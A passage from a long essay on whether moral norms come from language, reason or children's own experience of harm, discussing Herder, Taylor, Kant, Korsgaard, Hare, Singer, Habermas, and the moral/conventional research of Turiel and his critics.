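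Condillac imagined how two children alone in a desert might invent language. One cries out in distress, the other comes to connect the cry with its cause, and in time they make such cries on purpose, which gives them their first words. In *The Importance of Herder* (1995), Taylor endorses Herder's objection that the story assumes the children already understand that one thing can stand for another, which is what it should explain.

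Herder's own account, published in 1772, starts from a reflective awareness that he thought other animals lack. Taylor interprets this as a sense that a word can be the right one. A dog that comes to a whistle responds correctly if coming gets it dinner, but a child who calls a fox a dog has used the wrong word even if everybody understands her and she gets what she wants. Humboldt, who studied many languages, added that a word has its meaning only as part of a whole language, among the other words a speaker might have used.

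The theory implies that some moral feelings require language. A dog can be angry with the man who takes its bone, but it cannot be indignant, because being indignant involves thinking that he had no right to take it. Relationships can also depend on language. Citizens who have no notion of equality may be jealous of their rulers, but they cannot demand to be treated as equals or resent it when they are not.

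Jane O'Grady, in a review of *The Language Animal*, objects that Taylor has reversed Condillac's problem without solving it. If words have meaning only within a whole way of life, and that way of life depends on words, it is hard to see how either could begin. For the individual child, Taylor gives much the same answer as Bakhurst, also drawing on Tomasello's work on infants who share attention with adults before they talk. The drawback, as with Bakhurst's answer, is that crediting infants with more abilities before they talk leaves less for language to create.

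### Wanting revenge and thinking it base

Taylor's account of values centres on what he calls *strong evaluation*. Meijer's *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* (2018) traces the idea to the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who pointed out that people have desires about their desires. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette but wish they didn't want it. Taylor thought that people judge their own desires in two different ways.

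A man whose colleague has humiliated him in a meeting wants revenge, and he knows something that would ruin her. He may decide against using it because he is up for promotion and a scandal would hurt his chances. Taylor calls this *weak evaluation*. The man's two desires conflict only because of his circumstances, and once he is promoted he can take his revenge as well. But he may instead decide that revenge would be base, and that he doesn't want to be the sort of person who takes it. He would then reject it even if it were safe. This is *strong evaluation*, in which he judges the desire by a standard that does not depend on what he wants. Taylor thinks that to be a full human agent is "to exist in a space defined by distinctions of worth".

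In Taylor's view, the man needs words for this because "base" has meaning only by contrast with words like "noble", "petty" and "generous", as Humboldt would have expected. The words also affect what he feels. Someone who grew up among people who call revenge a debt of honour might feel the same rage after the same meeting, but he would think it base to let the matter drop. Both men evaluate strongly, and each learned from other speakers what counts as base.

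Taylor thinks language creates a great deal, but he also insists that these standards hold independently of anyone's desires or choices. Meijer quotes his warning that moral thinking can slide into "a celebration of our creative powers". His position is consistent if language creates the ability to see that revenge is base, and the indignation and shame that go with seeing it, but does not make revenge base. This is close to what McDowell says about the boy and his sister, and Taylor has the same difficulty explaining what the words enable people to see.

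### Two disagreements in one

Michael Forster, a historian of German philosophy, shares Taylor's admiration for Herder but thinks that Taylor's two families of theories combine two separate disagreements. One is about whether thoughts and purposes can exist without language, and the other is about whether the main job of language is to describe things. A philosopher can take either side on either question. Taylor counts the American philosopher Donald Davidson among the heirs of Locke because Davidson was interested in description, although Davidson agreed with Herder that there is no thought without language.

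The confusion matters because much of Taylor's evidence concerns description. He shows that people use language to perform rituals, start relationships and see one thing in terms of another, but all that could be true of creatures who had values before they had words. Forster also finds it strange that Taylor spends so little time on Herder's general claim that all thought depends on language. If true, that claim covers moral thought too. Otherwise, Taylor has to explain why a person could think about rivers without words but not about cruelty. His best attempt is the example of indignation, which depends on the assumption that nobody can think "he had no right" without being able to say something like it.

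Forster also objects that Taylor relies almost entirely on Herder's essay of 1772, which draws a sharp line between human speech and animal signs. In a later work Herder argued that the two are continuous, and Forster thinks this view is nearer the truth. He cites Irene Pepperberg's research with parrots as evidence that animals can do more with words than repeat what trainers have conditioned them to say. Taylor could reply that his theory does not depend on getting Herder right, and that a parrot is still a long way from judging its own wishes to be base. But if the difference between parrots and people is one of degree, some animal or small child may have the beginnings of a value without having a language.

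### What could count against them

Experiments can test very little of McDowell's view. If an ape compared two plans and chose the better one, he could accept the finding and deny that the ape had acted for a reason in his sense. He doubts that anyone can make sense of a creature born at home in the space of reasons. But he also holds that natural science cannot account for responsiveness to reasons, so a scientific account that adequately explained the difference between good and bad reasons would prove him wrong. He conceded in Münster that *Mind and World* contrasted reasons too simply with natural laws, since much of what animals do doesn't fit those laws well either.

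Bakhurst's argument is more open to being proved wrong because it relies on facts about infants. The philosopher Ian Hacking suggested that autistic children do not develop in the way Vygotsky described, and Bakhurst treats this as a question he has to answer. Many autistic children share attention with other people less readily than most children do. If some of them learn to reason well without much early pointing and shared attention, then these are only one way into the space of reasons.

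Taylor says that strong evaluation is essential to what anyone would recognise as normal human agency, not a mere "contingent fact" about people. This protects him from most counterexamples, because someone who had no strong evaluations would be in what he calls an identity crisis, and so would not count as a normal agent. Laitinen, in *Human agents as strong evaluators*, finds the phrase "identity crisis" potentially misleading. The most promising counterexample is a utilitarian who thinks that no desire is higher than any other and that only the total amount of happiness matters. Taylor replies, as Meijer sets out, that utilitarians think people *ought* to care about everyone's happiness, and admire those who do, which is itself strong evaluation. That is a good answer to utilitarians. It would not work against somebody who admired nothing and simply followed his strongest desire, though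 Taylor would say that such a person is damaged.

Taylor's claim that strong evaluation needs language is hard to refute by counterexample, because he regards expressive gesture as part of the same human capacity as speech, much as Reid allowed people to promise by signs. Suppose a deaf man who had grown up without any sign language had the chance to get even with a neighbour, turned it down, and showed by his gestures and face that he thought revenge beneath him. He would seem to have judged revenge base without having a word for it, but Taylor could welcome him as an example of his theory. To be a counterexample, the man would have to think revenge base without expressing it in any way, and then nobody else could tell that he thought so.

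## The view that moral norms are worked out by reason

One man may grow up thinking revenge is shameful, and another thinking honour requires it. Each can give reasons in the words he learned as a child. Rationalists believe the two men can also find out who is right, by reasoning that doesn't depend on those words.

A rationalist can accept Protagoras's account of how children get their norms and still hold that reason decides whether the norms are correct. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), argued that people could not get morality from examples, because they need a standard to tell which examples are good. He thought they could recognise even Jesus as holy only by comparing him with an idea of moral perfection they already had. This is doubtful as an account of childhood, since children copy adults long before they can judge them.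 Kant's argument is more convincing about justification, because an aunt's honesty cannot show a child that honesty is good.

Kant thought that ordinary people already use the right standard without being able to state it. He wrote that philosophy only makes them aware of the principle they have been using and teaches them nothing new about their duties.

### A promise nobody would believe

Kant's standard is a test for *maxims*, the principles on which people act. A maxim passes if someone could act on it and at the same time will that it become a universal law. In Kant's best-known example, a man needs money and knows that he will never be able to repay a loan, but also that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to repay it.

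The man must first state his maxim, which is roughly "when I am short of money, I will borrow some and promise to repay it, though I know I never will." He then imagines a world in which everyone who is short of money does the same. Lenders in that world would not believe a promise to repay, so he could not get a loan by making one. The maxim fails because he cannot consistently will that his promise get him the money and also will a world in which it could not.

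Kant distinguished this reasoning from prudence. The man might decide to be honest because a lie could ruin his credit, but that gives him no reason to be honest when he is sure of getting away with it. The test still gives him one, because his plan works only if most other people don't do the same, whether or not his lie does any damage.

Some maxims pass this part of the test but fail another. A prosperous man who resolves never to help anybody can imagine a world where no one helps anyone, but Kant thought the man could not will such a world, since he would sometimes need help himself. Kant also argued that no rational being could will that everyone neglect their talents, and he cited the South Sea Islanders as people who neglected theirs. He had never met any of them and was repeating what Europeans of his time said about their idleness, which is a small sign of how easily people can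 mistake what they have picked up from others for reasoning.

John Stuart Mill complained that Kant had found no contradiction in immoral rules, and had shown only that nobody would like the results if everyone followed them. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, answers that the contradiction is practical. A borrower who falsely promises to repay wants to get the money, but he also wills a world where such a promise would not get it for him. Anyone who defeats his own purposes in this way is irrational by ordinary standards, so Kant's test does not have to assume any morality.

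The test works best on acts that depend on a practice, as a lying promise depends on promising. It is harder to apply to killing, which works however many people do it. Korsgaard imagines someone who murders a rival to get a job, and argues that he could not enjoy the job securely if everyone who wanted it were ready to murder him. But she admits this does not cover killing for revenge, since the avenger wants nothing that he has to keep afterwards. So the test cannot settle the two men's disagreement about revenge, at least when the revenge is murder. Korsgaard thinks such cases are easily handled by another of Kant's principles, which tells people to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means.

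### Hegel's charge that the test is empty

A practice such as promising has to exist before anyone can abuse it, and the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel based an objection to Kant on this in 1803. Kant's example was a man who considers keeping a deposit that someone has left with him. Kant argued that if everyone did this, there would be no deposits. Hegel replied that a world without deposits involves no contradiction. He said Kant had taken property for granted, when the interesting question was why there should be property at all. If Hegel is right, Kant's test is empty until it is applied to a society's existing practices. Children would learn those practices from the people around them, and would use reason only to work out that they shouldn't cheat.

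Hegel thought that people find out their duties from institutions such as the family and the state, provided they can rationally endorse those institutions. He did not conclude that morality is just local custom. Sedgwick points out in *Metaphysics and Morality in Kant and Hegel* that Hegel and Kant both wanted to answer sceptics who doubt that practical judgments can be objective.

Korsgaard replies that Kant does not need to assume that everyone wants deposits to exist. The man in the example wants them to exist, because he is using them to get what he is after. He contradicts himself by relying on a practice while willing a world without it. This is a convincing answer about cheats, but it does not show whether a practice ought to exist. Suppose that a man in a slave-owning society agrees to look after a neighbour's slave, intending to let her escape. If everyone did this, nobody would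 leave slaves with their neighbours, and his plan would fail. He seems to fail Kant's test for the same reason as the man who keeps the deposit.

Korsgaard concedes that Kant's theory is least plausible when other people have already brought evil into the situation, as when a murderer asks where his victim is hiding. *Empty, Useless, and Dangerous*, a study of recent Kantian replies to Hegel, also finds that significant difficulties remain. Kant's principle that we must treat humanity as an end would condemn slavery, but a rationalist must still show that reason requires people to accept the principle.

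### Why a reflective person might have to value humanity

Korsgaard tried to show this in her lectures *The Sources of Normativity*, which The Tanner Lectures on Human Values (2024) has put online. She starts from the fact that people can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. Other animals, she thinks, cannot do this. A person who asks this question needs an answer before she can act, and the answer depends on her *practical identity*, a description under which she values herself. For example, a psychiatrist keeps her patients' secrets because she could not otherwise think of herself as a psychiatrist.

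Korsgaard admits that the argument so far is "in one sense empty". A man who thinks of himself above all as the son of a proud family may conclude that he has to take revenge. But she argues that being a son of that family gives him reasons because he is human, and human beings cannot act without some such identity. Whenever he treats his family's honour as a reason, he assumes that it matters whether he, a human being, has something to live by. So he has to value his own humanity to have any reasons.

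Korsgaard grants that consistency alone will not make someone care about other people, since he could agree that their humanity matters to them just as his does to him. But Wittgenstein argued that there could be no language that only one person could understand, and she thinks that reasons are public in the same way. If you call out my name, I cannot hear it as mere noise, and if I walk on I will feel that I owe you an excuse. If I am tormenting you and you ask how I would like it, I realise that I would resent it and think that my tormentor ought to stop.

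Korsgaard is a rationalist, but her argument relies on language at a crucial point, although any language would do. However, understanding what people want is not the same as having a reason to give it to them. A traveller who hears a robber demand his purse cannot help thinking about the purse, but he need not treat the robber's wish as a reason to hand it over. In a note, Korsgaard says more cautiously that we encounter other people's demands as candidates for being reasons. This is easier to believe, but it allows a person to consider a demand and decide that it is not a reason.

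Other philosophers have questioned her earlier steps. Nagel (1996), in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, asks why someone who steps back from their desires has to decide by reasons, which are general, instead of case by case. *Reciprocity Thesis in Kant and Hegel* argues that Kant failed to show that a free agent must be subject to ethical requirements, even on Korsgaard's reading.

### What a person takes on by saying "ought"

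R. M. Hare thought that speakers could use a word like "steal" without making a judgment, so he based his argument on the word "ought". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* describes two features he found in how people use "ought". It is *prescriptive*, meaning that anyone who sincerely says a person ought to do something is telling that person to do it. It is also *universalizable*, meaning that anyone who makes a judgment with "ought" has to make the same judgment about every situation of the same general kind, no matter who is in which position.

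In Hare's example, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors send their debtors to prison. If B simply decides to have A locked up, he makes no logical error. But if B says that he *ought* to have A locked up, he commits himself to the principle that C ought to have him locked up too, and he is unlikely to want that. It makes little difference if B has no debts, because the principle would still apply to him if he were in A's position.

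On this account, language supplies the form of a moral judgment but not its content. A child who has learned "ought" has learned what she must be ready to accept when she uses it. The word's meaning doesn't entail that debtors should go free, and B reaches that conclusion only because he doesn't want to go to prison. Words such as "steal", which Hanfling discussed, leave a child dependent on the moral views of whoever taught her to talk, but she can use Hare's "ought" to challenge those views. The girl in the devout village, for example, can ask her elders whether they would want to be punished for their beliefs if they were in the minority.

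The elders might say yes. Hare called such people *fanatics*, by which he meant people so committed to an ideal that they would accept suffering for it themselves, and in 1963 he conceded that his argument could not persuade them. He later tried to answer them by arguing that truly imagining yourself in someone else's position means taking on that person's preferences. Anyone who prescribes for every position therefore has to give equal weight to everyone's preferences. The result is a form of utilitarianism, in which the right act is the one that best satisfies people's preferences overall. Many philosophers doubted that so much could follow from the meaning of a few words, and they seem to be right.

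Hare accepted that B also has a simpler way out, which is to stop saying "ought" and just send A to prison. Late in life Hare described a dream in which he stood on a misty mountaintop, pleased to have found a way of answering moral questions rationally. Then the mist cleared, and he saw all around him the graves of philosophers who had thought the same.

### Sharing out the nuts

In *The Expanding Circle*, the Australian philosopher Peter Singer (1981) bases his account on people's demands that others justify what they do. It is harder to stop these demands than to give up a word. A dog can growl at one stranger and wag its tail at another without having to justify the difference. But suppose a woman in an early human tribe says she may take other people's nuts and nobody may take hers. The others will ask what makes her special, and "because I gain by it" will not satisfy them. She might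 say that the best fighters deserve a larger share. Even if this is only an excuse, it commits her to taking less when she can no longer fight.

Singer admits that the example is artificial, since early peoples probably followed custom without much questioning. Custom involves some reasoning, because people have to decide which cases are alike. It is impartial at least in form, but it can still oppress whole groups, such as women or the poor. In time people discover that their neighbours live differently, and someone like Socrates asks why anyone should follow the customs of Athens.

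Singer compares reasoning to an escalator. A person may step on intending to go only a few metres, then find it hard to get off before the end. He thinks people used to justifying themselves to their own group will tend to do the same with outsiders. Plato urged Greeks not to enslave other Greeks in war, though he had no objection to their enslaving foreigners. In 1790 the French National Assembly abolished a law that confiscated the property of foreigners who died in France, on the ground that it was contrary to human brotherhood. Singer thinks this reasoning ends at the principle that similar interests count equally, whoever has them.

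These examples show that some people widened the circle of moral concern, but not that reasoning made them do it. Trade, religion or pressure from the people outside might equally have been the cause. A tribe has to justify itself to its own members because they can make trouble if it doesn't, but foreigners and slaves often can't. Singer concedes that the need for public justification would not by itself extend a group's concern beyond its own borders, so he has to rely on the escalator of reason to explain that step.

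Singer's argument for the last step has a further weakness. He asks whether any rival principle, such as "never lie", is just somebody's preference. If it is, it should count for no more than other preferences. If it is supposed to be true whatever anyone's interests are, he finds such a truth mysterious. The same question applies to his own principle. He answers that it relies only on the facts that people have interests and can take a broader view of them. But he insists elsewhere in the book that no one can work out what to do from facts alone.

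### How far the comparison with mathematics goes

Singer uses mathematics as a model for the growth of ethics. The people who first counted by cutting notches in sticks did not know that counting would lead to square roots and calculus. Pupils learn arithmetic from their teachers, in one language or another, but they can also check it for themselves. Singer retells the story of how Hobbes came across a theorem in Euclid, swore it was impossible, and traced the proof back through earlier theorems until he reached axioms he could not reject. If people could check moral norms in this way, it would not matter who had taught them the norms.

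The comparison holds well for consistency. B can discover that his judgment about A conflicts with what he wants for himself, much as Hobbes discovered his mistake about the theorem, and a different upbringing would not remove the conflict.

The comparison with mathematics holds less well for axioms. Mathematicians who disagree about one of Euclid's axioms can each work out what follows from their own version, and both geometries are legitimate, but two people who disagree about whether to free a slave cannot both get their way. Careful reasoners in ethics also reach very different conclusions. Kant thought it wrong to lie even to a murderer, whereas Singer thinks the rule against lying is sound only as far as it serves everyone's interests.

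A rationalist can reply that people have more to lose in ethics than in mathematics. Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* that if a theorem about the angles of a triangle had threatened anyone's power, the powerful would have burned the geometry books. Self-interest may explain why slave owners defended slavery, but not why Kant and Singer disagree about lying.

### Reasoning inside a tradition

The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre explained such disagreements differently in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988). He argued that the two sides often do not share a standard for what counts as a good reason. Everyone has to obey the laws of logic, but people get their starting premises from a tradition, such as the one that runs from Aristotle to Thomas Aquinas. MacIntyre thought that the neutral reasoner to whom modern philosophers appeal also belongs to a tradition, the liberal one. He held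 that to understand a rival tradition properly, a person has to learn its language as a child would, as a "second first language". His argument extends the immersion view from moral norms to reasoning.

MacIntyre denied that this made him a relativist. He argued that a tradition can run into problems that it cannot solve by its own standards. Its members may then find in a rival tradition both a solution and an explanation of why their own tradition could not provide one.

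A rationalist can use this point against MacIntyre. If people can see that a rival tradition has done better, they must share some standard with it, even if it is only that solving a problem is better than leaving it unsolved. In The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, Korsgaard makes a related reply to communitarians, who think that people need ties to particular communities and traditions, though she names Michael Sandel, not MacIntyre. She says that anyone who argues that human beings need such ties is pleading on behalf of all human beings and no longer speaking only as a member of one community.

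Both replies seem right, but they establish less than Kant wanted. If a standard helps people notice when their tradition has failed, they could use it to correct norms they learned from others, but someone with no norms could not use it to decide which ones to adopt.

### Reasoning that takes more than one person

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas accepts this more limited role for reason, but argues that people must reason together. In *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983), he holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could freely accept what would happen if it were generally followed. Kant's borrower tests his maxim alone. Habermas thinks this is not enough, because a person may misjudge what others want, and even the words he uses to describe his own interests come from his upbringing. Habermas therefore argues that the people affected must discuss the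 norm, without anyone being excluded or threatened.

Habermas defends these conditions by arguing that anyone who seriously tries to convince others already assumes them. A man who said "we reached the right answer by keeping the women out of the room" would give his listeners a reason to doubt the answer. The conditions come from the practice of arguing, so they do not depend on the moral vocabulary of any particular language.

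This gives Habermas an answer to Hegel. He agrees that people bring their norms to discussion from the lives they already lead, and he holds that discussion sorts out which ones deserve to survive. Through discussion, people can also reject practices that Kant's test takes as given. The man who meant to let his neighbour's slave escape failed that test because he abused an arrangement between slave owners. In Habermas's discussion, the slave would have a say about the arrangement, and it is hard to imagine her accepting it.

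However, slave owners do not invite their slaves to such discussions, so somebody has to imagine what the slaves would say. This is the solitary reasoning that Habermas wanted to replace. Infants and animals could not take part even if invited. A slave owner also does not have to argue with anyone he would rather command. Habermas replies that nobody can give up reasoning with others altogether, because people depend on it to raise children and keep a sense of who they are, but a slave owner can do all of this reasoning with other slave owners.

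## The view that children build morality from the harm they see

The people in Kant's and Habermas's arguments are adults who can state a principle and defend it. Some psychologists think that small children also work out moral norms for themselves, years before they could follow such an argument. They call their view *constructivism*. Its central idea, as Dahl and Srinivasan explain in *Moral Development* (2026), is that children neither inherit their moral views nor copy them from their parents, but form them by making sense of their dealings with other people. (Philosophers use the same word for a theory about what makes moral claims true, which is a separate matter.)

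The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget began this line of research with a 1932 book. He told children about one boy who broke fifteen cups by accident and another who broke a single cup while trying to sneak some jam, and asked which was naughtier. According to Macmillan's *Moral Judgment*, children under six typically chose the boy who broke fifteen cups, and older children chose the boy who was sneaking jam. Piaget thought that young children follow rules because adults impose them. He thought they learn the purpose of rules mainly by dealing with other children, with whom they can argue as equals.

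Kohlberg, who asked people whether Heinz should steal the drug, extended Piaget's account to six stages. *Recognizing Moral Identity as a Cultural Construct* describes the stages as running from avoiding punishment to universal principles of justice. It cites a review of 75 studies in 23 countries which found that the first four stages may be universal. If they are, children are probably not just copying the adults around them, because adults differ a good deal between countries. But Kohlberg also thought that to a child of four, "wrong" means little more than "likely to get you punished". On this view, the child could not tell a cruel act from bad manners if both got her the same scolding.

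### What a child can learn at the swings

Elliot Turiel, an American psychologist who studied under Kohlberg, thought that both men had underrated small children. His example is a nursery-school boy who wants a swing that another boy is using, so he pushes the other boy off and hits him. In a 1983 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Turiel describes how a child who sees this could conclude that it is wrong without being told. She sees that the victim is in pain, and she knows from experience what pain is like. She considers why the first boy did it and decides that wanting a turn is not a good enough reason. Then she imagines the same scene without the push, finds it better, and infers that people ought not to hit each other.

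Hanfling thought a child learns that acts like stealing are wrong by learning words like "steal". If Turiel is right, she can object to such an act after seeing the harm it does, before she learns the word for it. But wearing pyjamas to school hurts nobody, so she can't work out in the same way that it is wrong and has to find out from other people what the school expects.

Nucci and Turiel (1976), in *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children*, looked for these two kinds of experience in preschools around Santa Cruz, California, and reported on 98 incidents at four schools. When a child hurt another child or took something from him, children responded in more than four-fifths of the cases. Nearly all who responded were the victims, who often cried, shouted or hit back. When a child made a mess or jumped rope indoors, the only person to respond was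 nearly always an adult. Adults reacted about equally strongly to both kinds of offence. One teacher was so angry about crayon marks that she told the boy responsible to scrub them off after school. The children therefore could not have learned the difference between the two kinds of offence from how cross the adults became.

These records are also consistent with the immersion view. When adults did step in after one child had harmed another, 85% of their responses mentioned the victim's loss or feelings, or encouraged the victim to speak up about them. When a child broke a convention, adults mostly gave orders or asked for better behaviour. A child who paid attention only to what adults said could therefore also learn that hitting is wrong because of what it does to the victim, while jumping rope indoors is wrong because there is a rule against it.

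Turiel's description of the child's reasoning has gaps as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks how she knows which motives are good enough, and why she prefers the scene in which nobody gets hurt. Even if she prefers it, it doesn't follow that people *ought* not to hit each other, since she may also prefer sunny days to rainy ones. The source of the "ought" still has to be explained. A nativist would say she was born with it, and a defender of the immersion view would say she learned it from the people who have been telling her "no" since she was a baby.

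### Asking about swings and pyjamas

To test whether children distinguish the two kinds of rule, Turiel and his colleagues developed what psychologists now call the *moral/conventional task*. An experimenter describes a child pushing another off a swing and asks whether that was wrong. The experimenter then asks whether it would be all right if the teacher said there was no rule against it, and whether it would be all right at another school or in another country. Finally, the child has to say why it is wrong. Turiel counted a child's judgment as moral if the child thought the push was wrong whatever the teacher said and wherever it happened. He expected children to explain such judgments by citing harm, unfairness or somebody's rights.

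The experimenter asks the same questions about a child who wears pyjamas to school. A child who sees this as a breach of convention also says it is wrong, but she thinks the teacher could allow it and that another school might have a different rule. Her reason is that the teacher said so, or that people don't dress like that at school.

By their fourth birthday, and often earlier, most children gave systematically different answers about breaking moral rules and breaking conventional ones. *The Development of Moral and Social Judgments* (Turiel and Banas, 2020) quotes a five-year-old boy who was asked whether hitting would be all right if someone in charge permitted it. He said no: "It hurts other people, hurting is not good." *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* counts more than 100 studies in this tradition. Children's behaviour also fits their answers. Three-year-olds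 enforce moral rules on everyone but conventional rules only on members of their own group, according to *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions*.

Turiel and Banas also describe studies of children from Amish-Mennonite, Dutch Reform Calvinist and Orthodox Jewish communities. Most of these children said that stealing and hitting would be wrong even if there were nothing about them in the Bible, and that other religions should have rules against them. Most also said that other religions could have different rules about things like the day of worship. This is strong evidence against the view that children get their morality from authority, because these children had been taught that both kinds of rule came from God. It is weaker evidence against the immersion view, since their parents may have talked about the victim when they forbade hitting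 and about God when they forbade work on the Sabbath.

In *No Fair!* (Yucel, Brence and Vaish, 2026), 62 American four-year-olds watched short videos and rated harmful acts, such as hitting, as worse than breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to school. The researchers then asked 30 of them whether the acts they had called bad would be okay if their teacher said so. The children said "not okay" 70% of the time for harmful acts and 64% of the time for broken conventions, a difference that could be due to chance. An earlier study of four-year-olds had a similar result. These children were not simply obedient, as Kohlberg would have expected, because they usually said that even a broken convention would not be okay with the teacher's permission. But they may have thought hitting worse than wearing pyjamas without thinking it wrong in a different way. A result from 30 children is not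 enough to overturn a hundred studies, but it is a reason to be less sure about the age at which the distinction appears.

The children in this experiment also rated unfair sharing as no worse than breaking a convention, even when the two children they were judging had helped equally to carry some chalk outside before one took more of it. Turiel counts fairness as part of morality, so this result does not easily fit his theory. But Yucel and colleagues point to earlier work in which children judged unfairness more harshly when the researchers drew attention to the harm it did, for instance by saying that the victim was sad. That fits Turiel's idea that children start from harm they can see. It also means they may need somebody to tell them about harm that is harder to see.

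Turiel borrowed his test from philosophers. His question about other schools, for example, is a version of Hare's idea that a moral judgment must apply to every similar case. Philosophers have never agreed that all moral judgments have this feature, and *A commitment account of norm externalisation* (2025) still reports "much debate" about whether anyone can clearly separate moral norms from other norms. The experiments show that children treat different rules differently, which is enough to refute Kohlberg's account of young children. They don't show whether the rules that pass Turiel's test are the moral ones, a question that becomes pressing when the participants come from outside American suburbs.

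### The widow who eats fish

The best-known challenge to Turiel is *Culture and moral development* (1987), by Richard Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller. They interviewed adults and children aged five to thirteen from Brahman and "Untouchable" families in Bhubaneswar, a Hindu temple town in eastern India, and from Christian and Jewish families in Hyde Park, the neighbourhood around the University of Chicago. They asked about food, dress, funerals, sleeping arrangements and much else.

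In one of their cases, a man kicks a dog sleeping on the road. Both groups thought this was wrong and treated it as a moral matter. In another, an eldest son has a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death, and in a third, a widow eats fish two or three times a week. The Americans saw nothing wrong with either act, but the Indians thought both were seriously wrong, and based on their answers to the follow-up questions, both counted as moral offences. Very few of the acts the Indians condemned counted as mere breaches of convention.

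Shweder and his colleagues proposed a "social communication" theory to explain this, in which children learn morality from people they called the "local guardians of the moral order" (quoted in Wainryb's *Moral Development in Culture*). A girl in Bhubaneswar would learn that widows must not eat fish by hearing what her parents and neighbours say about widows who do, and by seeing how they treat them. She would learn about kicking dogs in the same way. This theory is close to the immersion view, and it implies that American children also learn their sharp distinction between morals and manners at home.

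Wainryb, who belongs to Turiel's school, complains that cultural psychologists such as Shweder have said little about how this transmission works. She also thinks they write as though everyone in a culture agreed, when people with less power often resent its customs. Both complaints seem fair, but a theory of how most people come to accept a custom can be right even if it does not explain why others reject it.

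Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied to the study in the same volume, Kagan and Lamb's *The Emergence of Morality in Young Children* (1987). They argued that both groups start from the principle that it is wrong to cause harm, and disagree only about facts. The people of Bhubaneswar believed that if a son ate chicken so soon after his father's death, his father's soul would not receive salvation. They also believed that fish was a "hot" food that would arouse the widow's sexual appetite, and that she might then have sex, which would offend her dead husband's spirit and lead to great suffering. An American who believed all this would probably condemn the son and the widow as well.

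This is a good answer to the claim that the two groups have different moralities, but it concedes a lot to the view that children learn morality through language. A child can see that a kick hurts a dog, but she can't see a chicken dinner harm her grandfather's soul, and she will believe that it does only if somebody tells her. So even if every child works out for herself that harm is wrong, she may learn most of what she considers harmful from what other people say.

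People might also condemn the widow first and think of the harm afterwards. The American psychologist Jonathan Haidt therefore designed cases that should strike people as wrong but harmless, and asked whether anyone was hurt. In one, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. In another, a man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking it. People in Recife, a poor city in north-eastern Brazil, were more likely than people in Philadelphia to treat such acts as moral offences. But within each city, poorer people were more likely to do so than richer people, and this difference was larger than the difference between the cities.

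Both Shweder and Haidt asked whether someone who did the act should be stopped or punished, and counted a "yes" towards classing the act as a moral offence. Turiel's school objects that people also punish breaches of convention. Berniūnas and colleagues avoided this problem in two later studies (2016 and 2020) by using questions much closer to Turiel's, and they also asked about harm. Participants still judged many acts they called harmless to be wrong in the way Turiel reserves for moral offences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the question as still open.

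In 1991, Turiel and two colleagues reported a similar finding among American students. Many thought incest was wrong in every country, whatever the law said, but explained this by what is normal or natural rather than by harm. The researchers chose not to call these judgments moral. They were free to define the word that way, but it makes the claim that morality is about harm, justice and rights partly a matter of definition.

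The philosopher Shaun Nichols has suggested that feeling explains these results better than reasoning does. In his view, children learn all their rules from other people, and the rules against upsetting things come to seem binding regardless of what anyone says. He tested this by asking people about a dinner guest who spits in his water glass and then drinks from it. They tended to say that this would be wrong even if the hosts allowed it, although it does not seem to hurt anybody. But when Royzman, Leeman and Baron repeated the experiment in 2009 and asked whether anyone was negatively affected, 71% said that the other guests were. People see harm in more acts than experimenters expect, which supports Turiel's theory here but also makes it harder to test.

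### Spanking, whipping and orders

The evidence from Bhubaneswar and Recife concerns acts that seem harmless, at least to outsiders. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) tested Turiel's theory with harmful acts. On that theory, people who condemn an act because it causes harm should condemn it no matter who permits it or when it happens. Researchers had tested this only with playground offences such as pulling hair, even when the participants were psychopathic murderers in prison. Kelly and colleagues asked 1,635 adults online about harsher cases.

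In one case, a teacher spanks a disruptive boy who keeps hitting other children. 5% of participants said this was OK when the law and the principal forbade it, but 44% did when both allowed it. In another, a sergeant threatens and physically abuses trainee commandos in mock interrogations. 9% accepted this when it was against orders, and 58% did when it was not. Many people also thought whipping a drunken sailor was all right for a ship's officer three hundred years ago, but not in 2004.

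These figures are less damaging to Turiel than they first appear. Most people objected to the spanking even when the teacher had permission, and 78% objected to a whipping that nobody had prohibited. Only 11% thought slavery was OK in ancient Greece and Rome, compared with 7% for the American South. A sergeant who abuses trainees against orders is also disobeying his superiors, and some participants may have condemned him for that. But in a case about hitting, the standard example of Turiel's school, 52% accepted the act when no one had prohibited it, compared with 14% when someone had.

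The effect also appears outside internet surveys. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, a 2015 study by Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, found that adults, most of them in small-scale societies, tended to condemn wrongs less if the wrongs had happened long ago or far away, or if local authorities approved of them. If the five-year-old who said that no teacher could make hitting all right grows up like these adults, he will become more willing to let authorities decide what is wrong.

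Social domain theorists, as Turiel's followers call themselves, answer by distinguishing simple cases from complicated ones. Pushing a child off a swing does harm and has almost no justification. In complicated cases, people have to weigh harm against something else, a process Turiel and Banas call *coordination*. Their example is a runaway trolley, where saving five people means killing one, but the point applies equally to a teacher who spanks a boy to protect his classmates. *The morality of harm* (2009), written in response to Kelly and colleagues, also starts from the range of concerns people weigh when judging harmful acts.

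Children do some of this weighing themselves. In one study that Turiel and Banas describe, most children aged six to eleven thought it was fine to call another child "stupid" in a game whose rules required it, as long as all the players knew the rules and nobody meant to be hurtful. None of them accepted a game in which players pushed one another to the ground.

The answer is plausible, and it probably explains many of Kelly's results. But it leaves Turiel's child with less to discover on her own. At the swings, she can see that the push hurts, and the other boy's only excuse is that he wanted a turn. When a father beats his son with a belt, she can see that this hurts too, but her elders may tell her that the boy deserved it and that it's for his own good. She can't check either claim by seeing that he is hurt.

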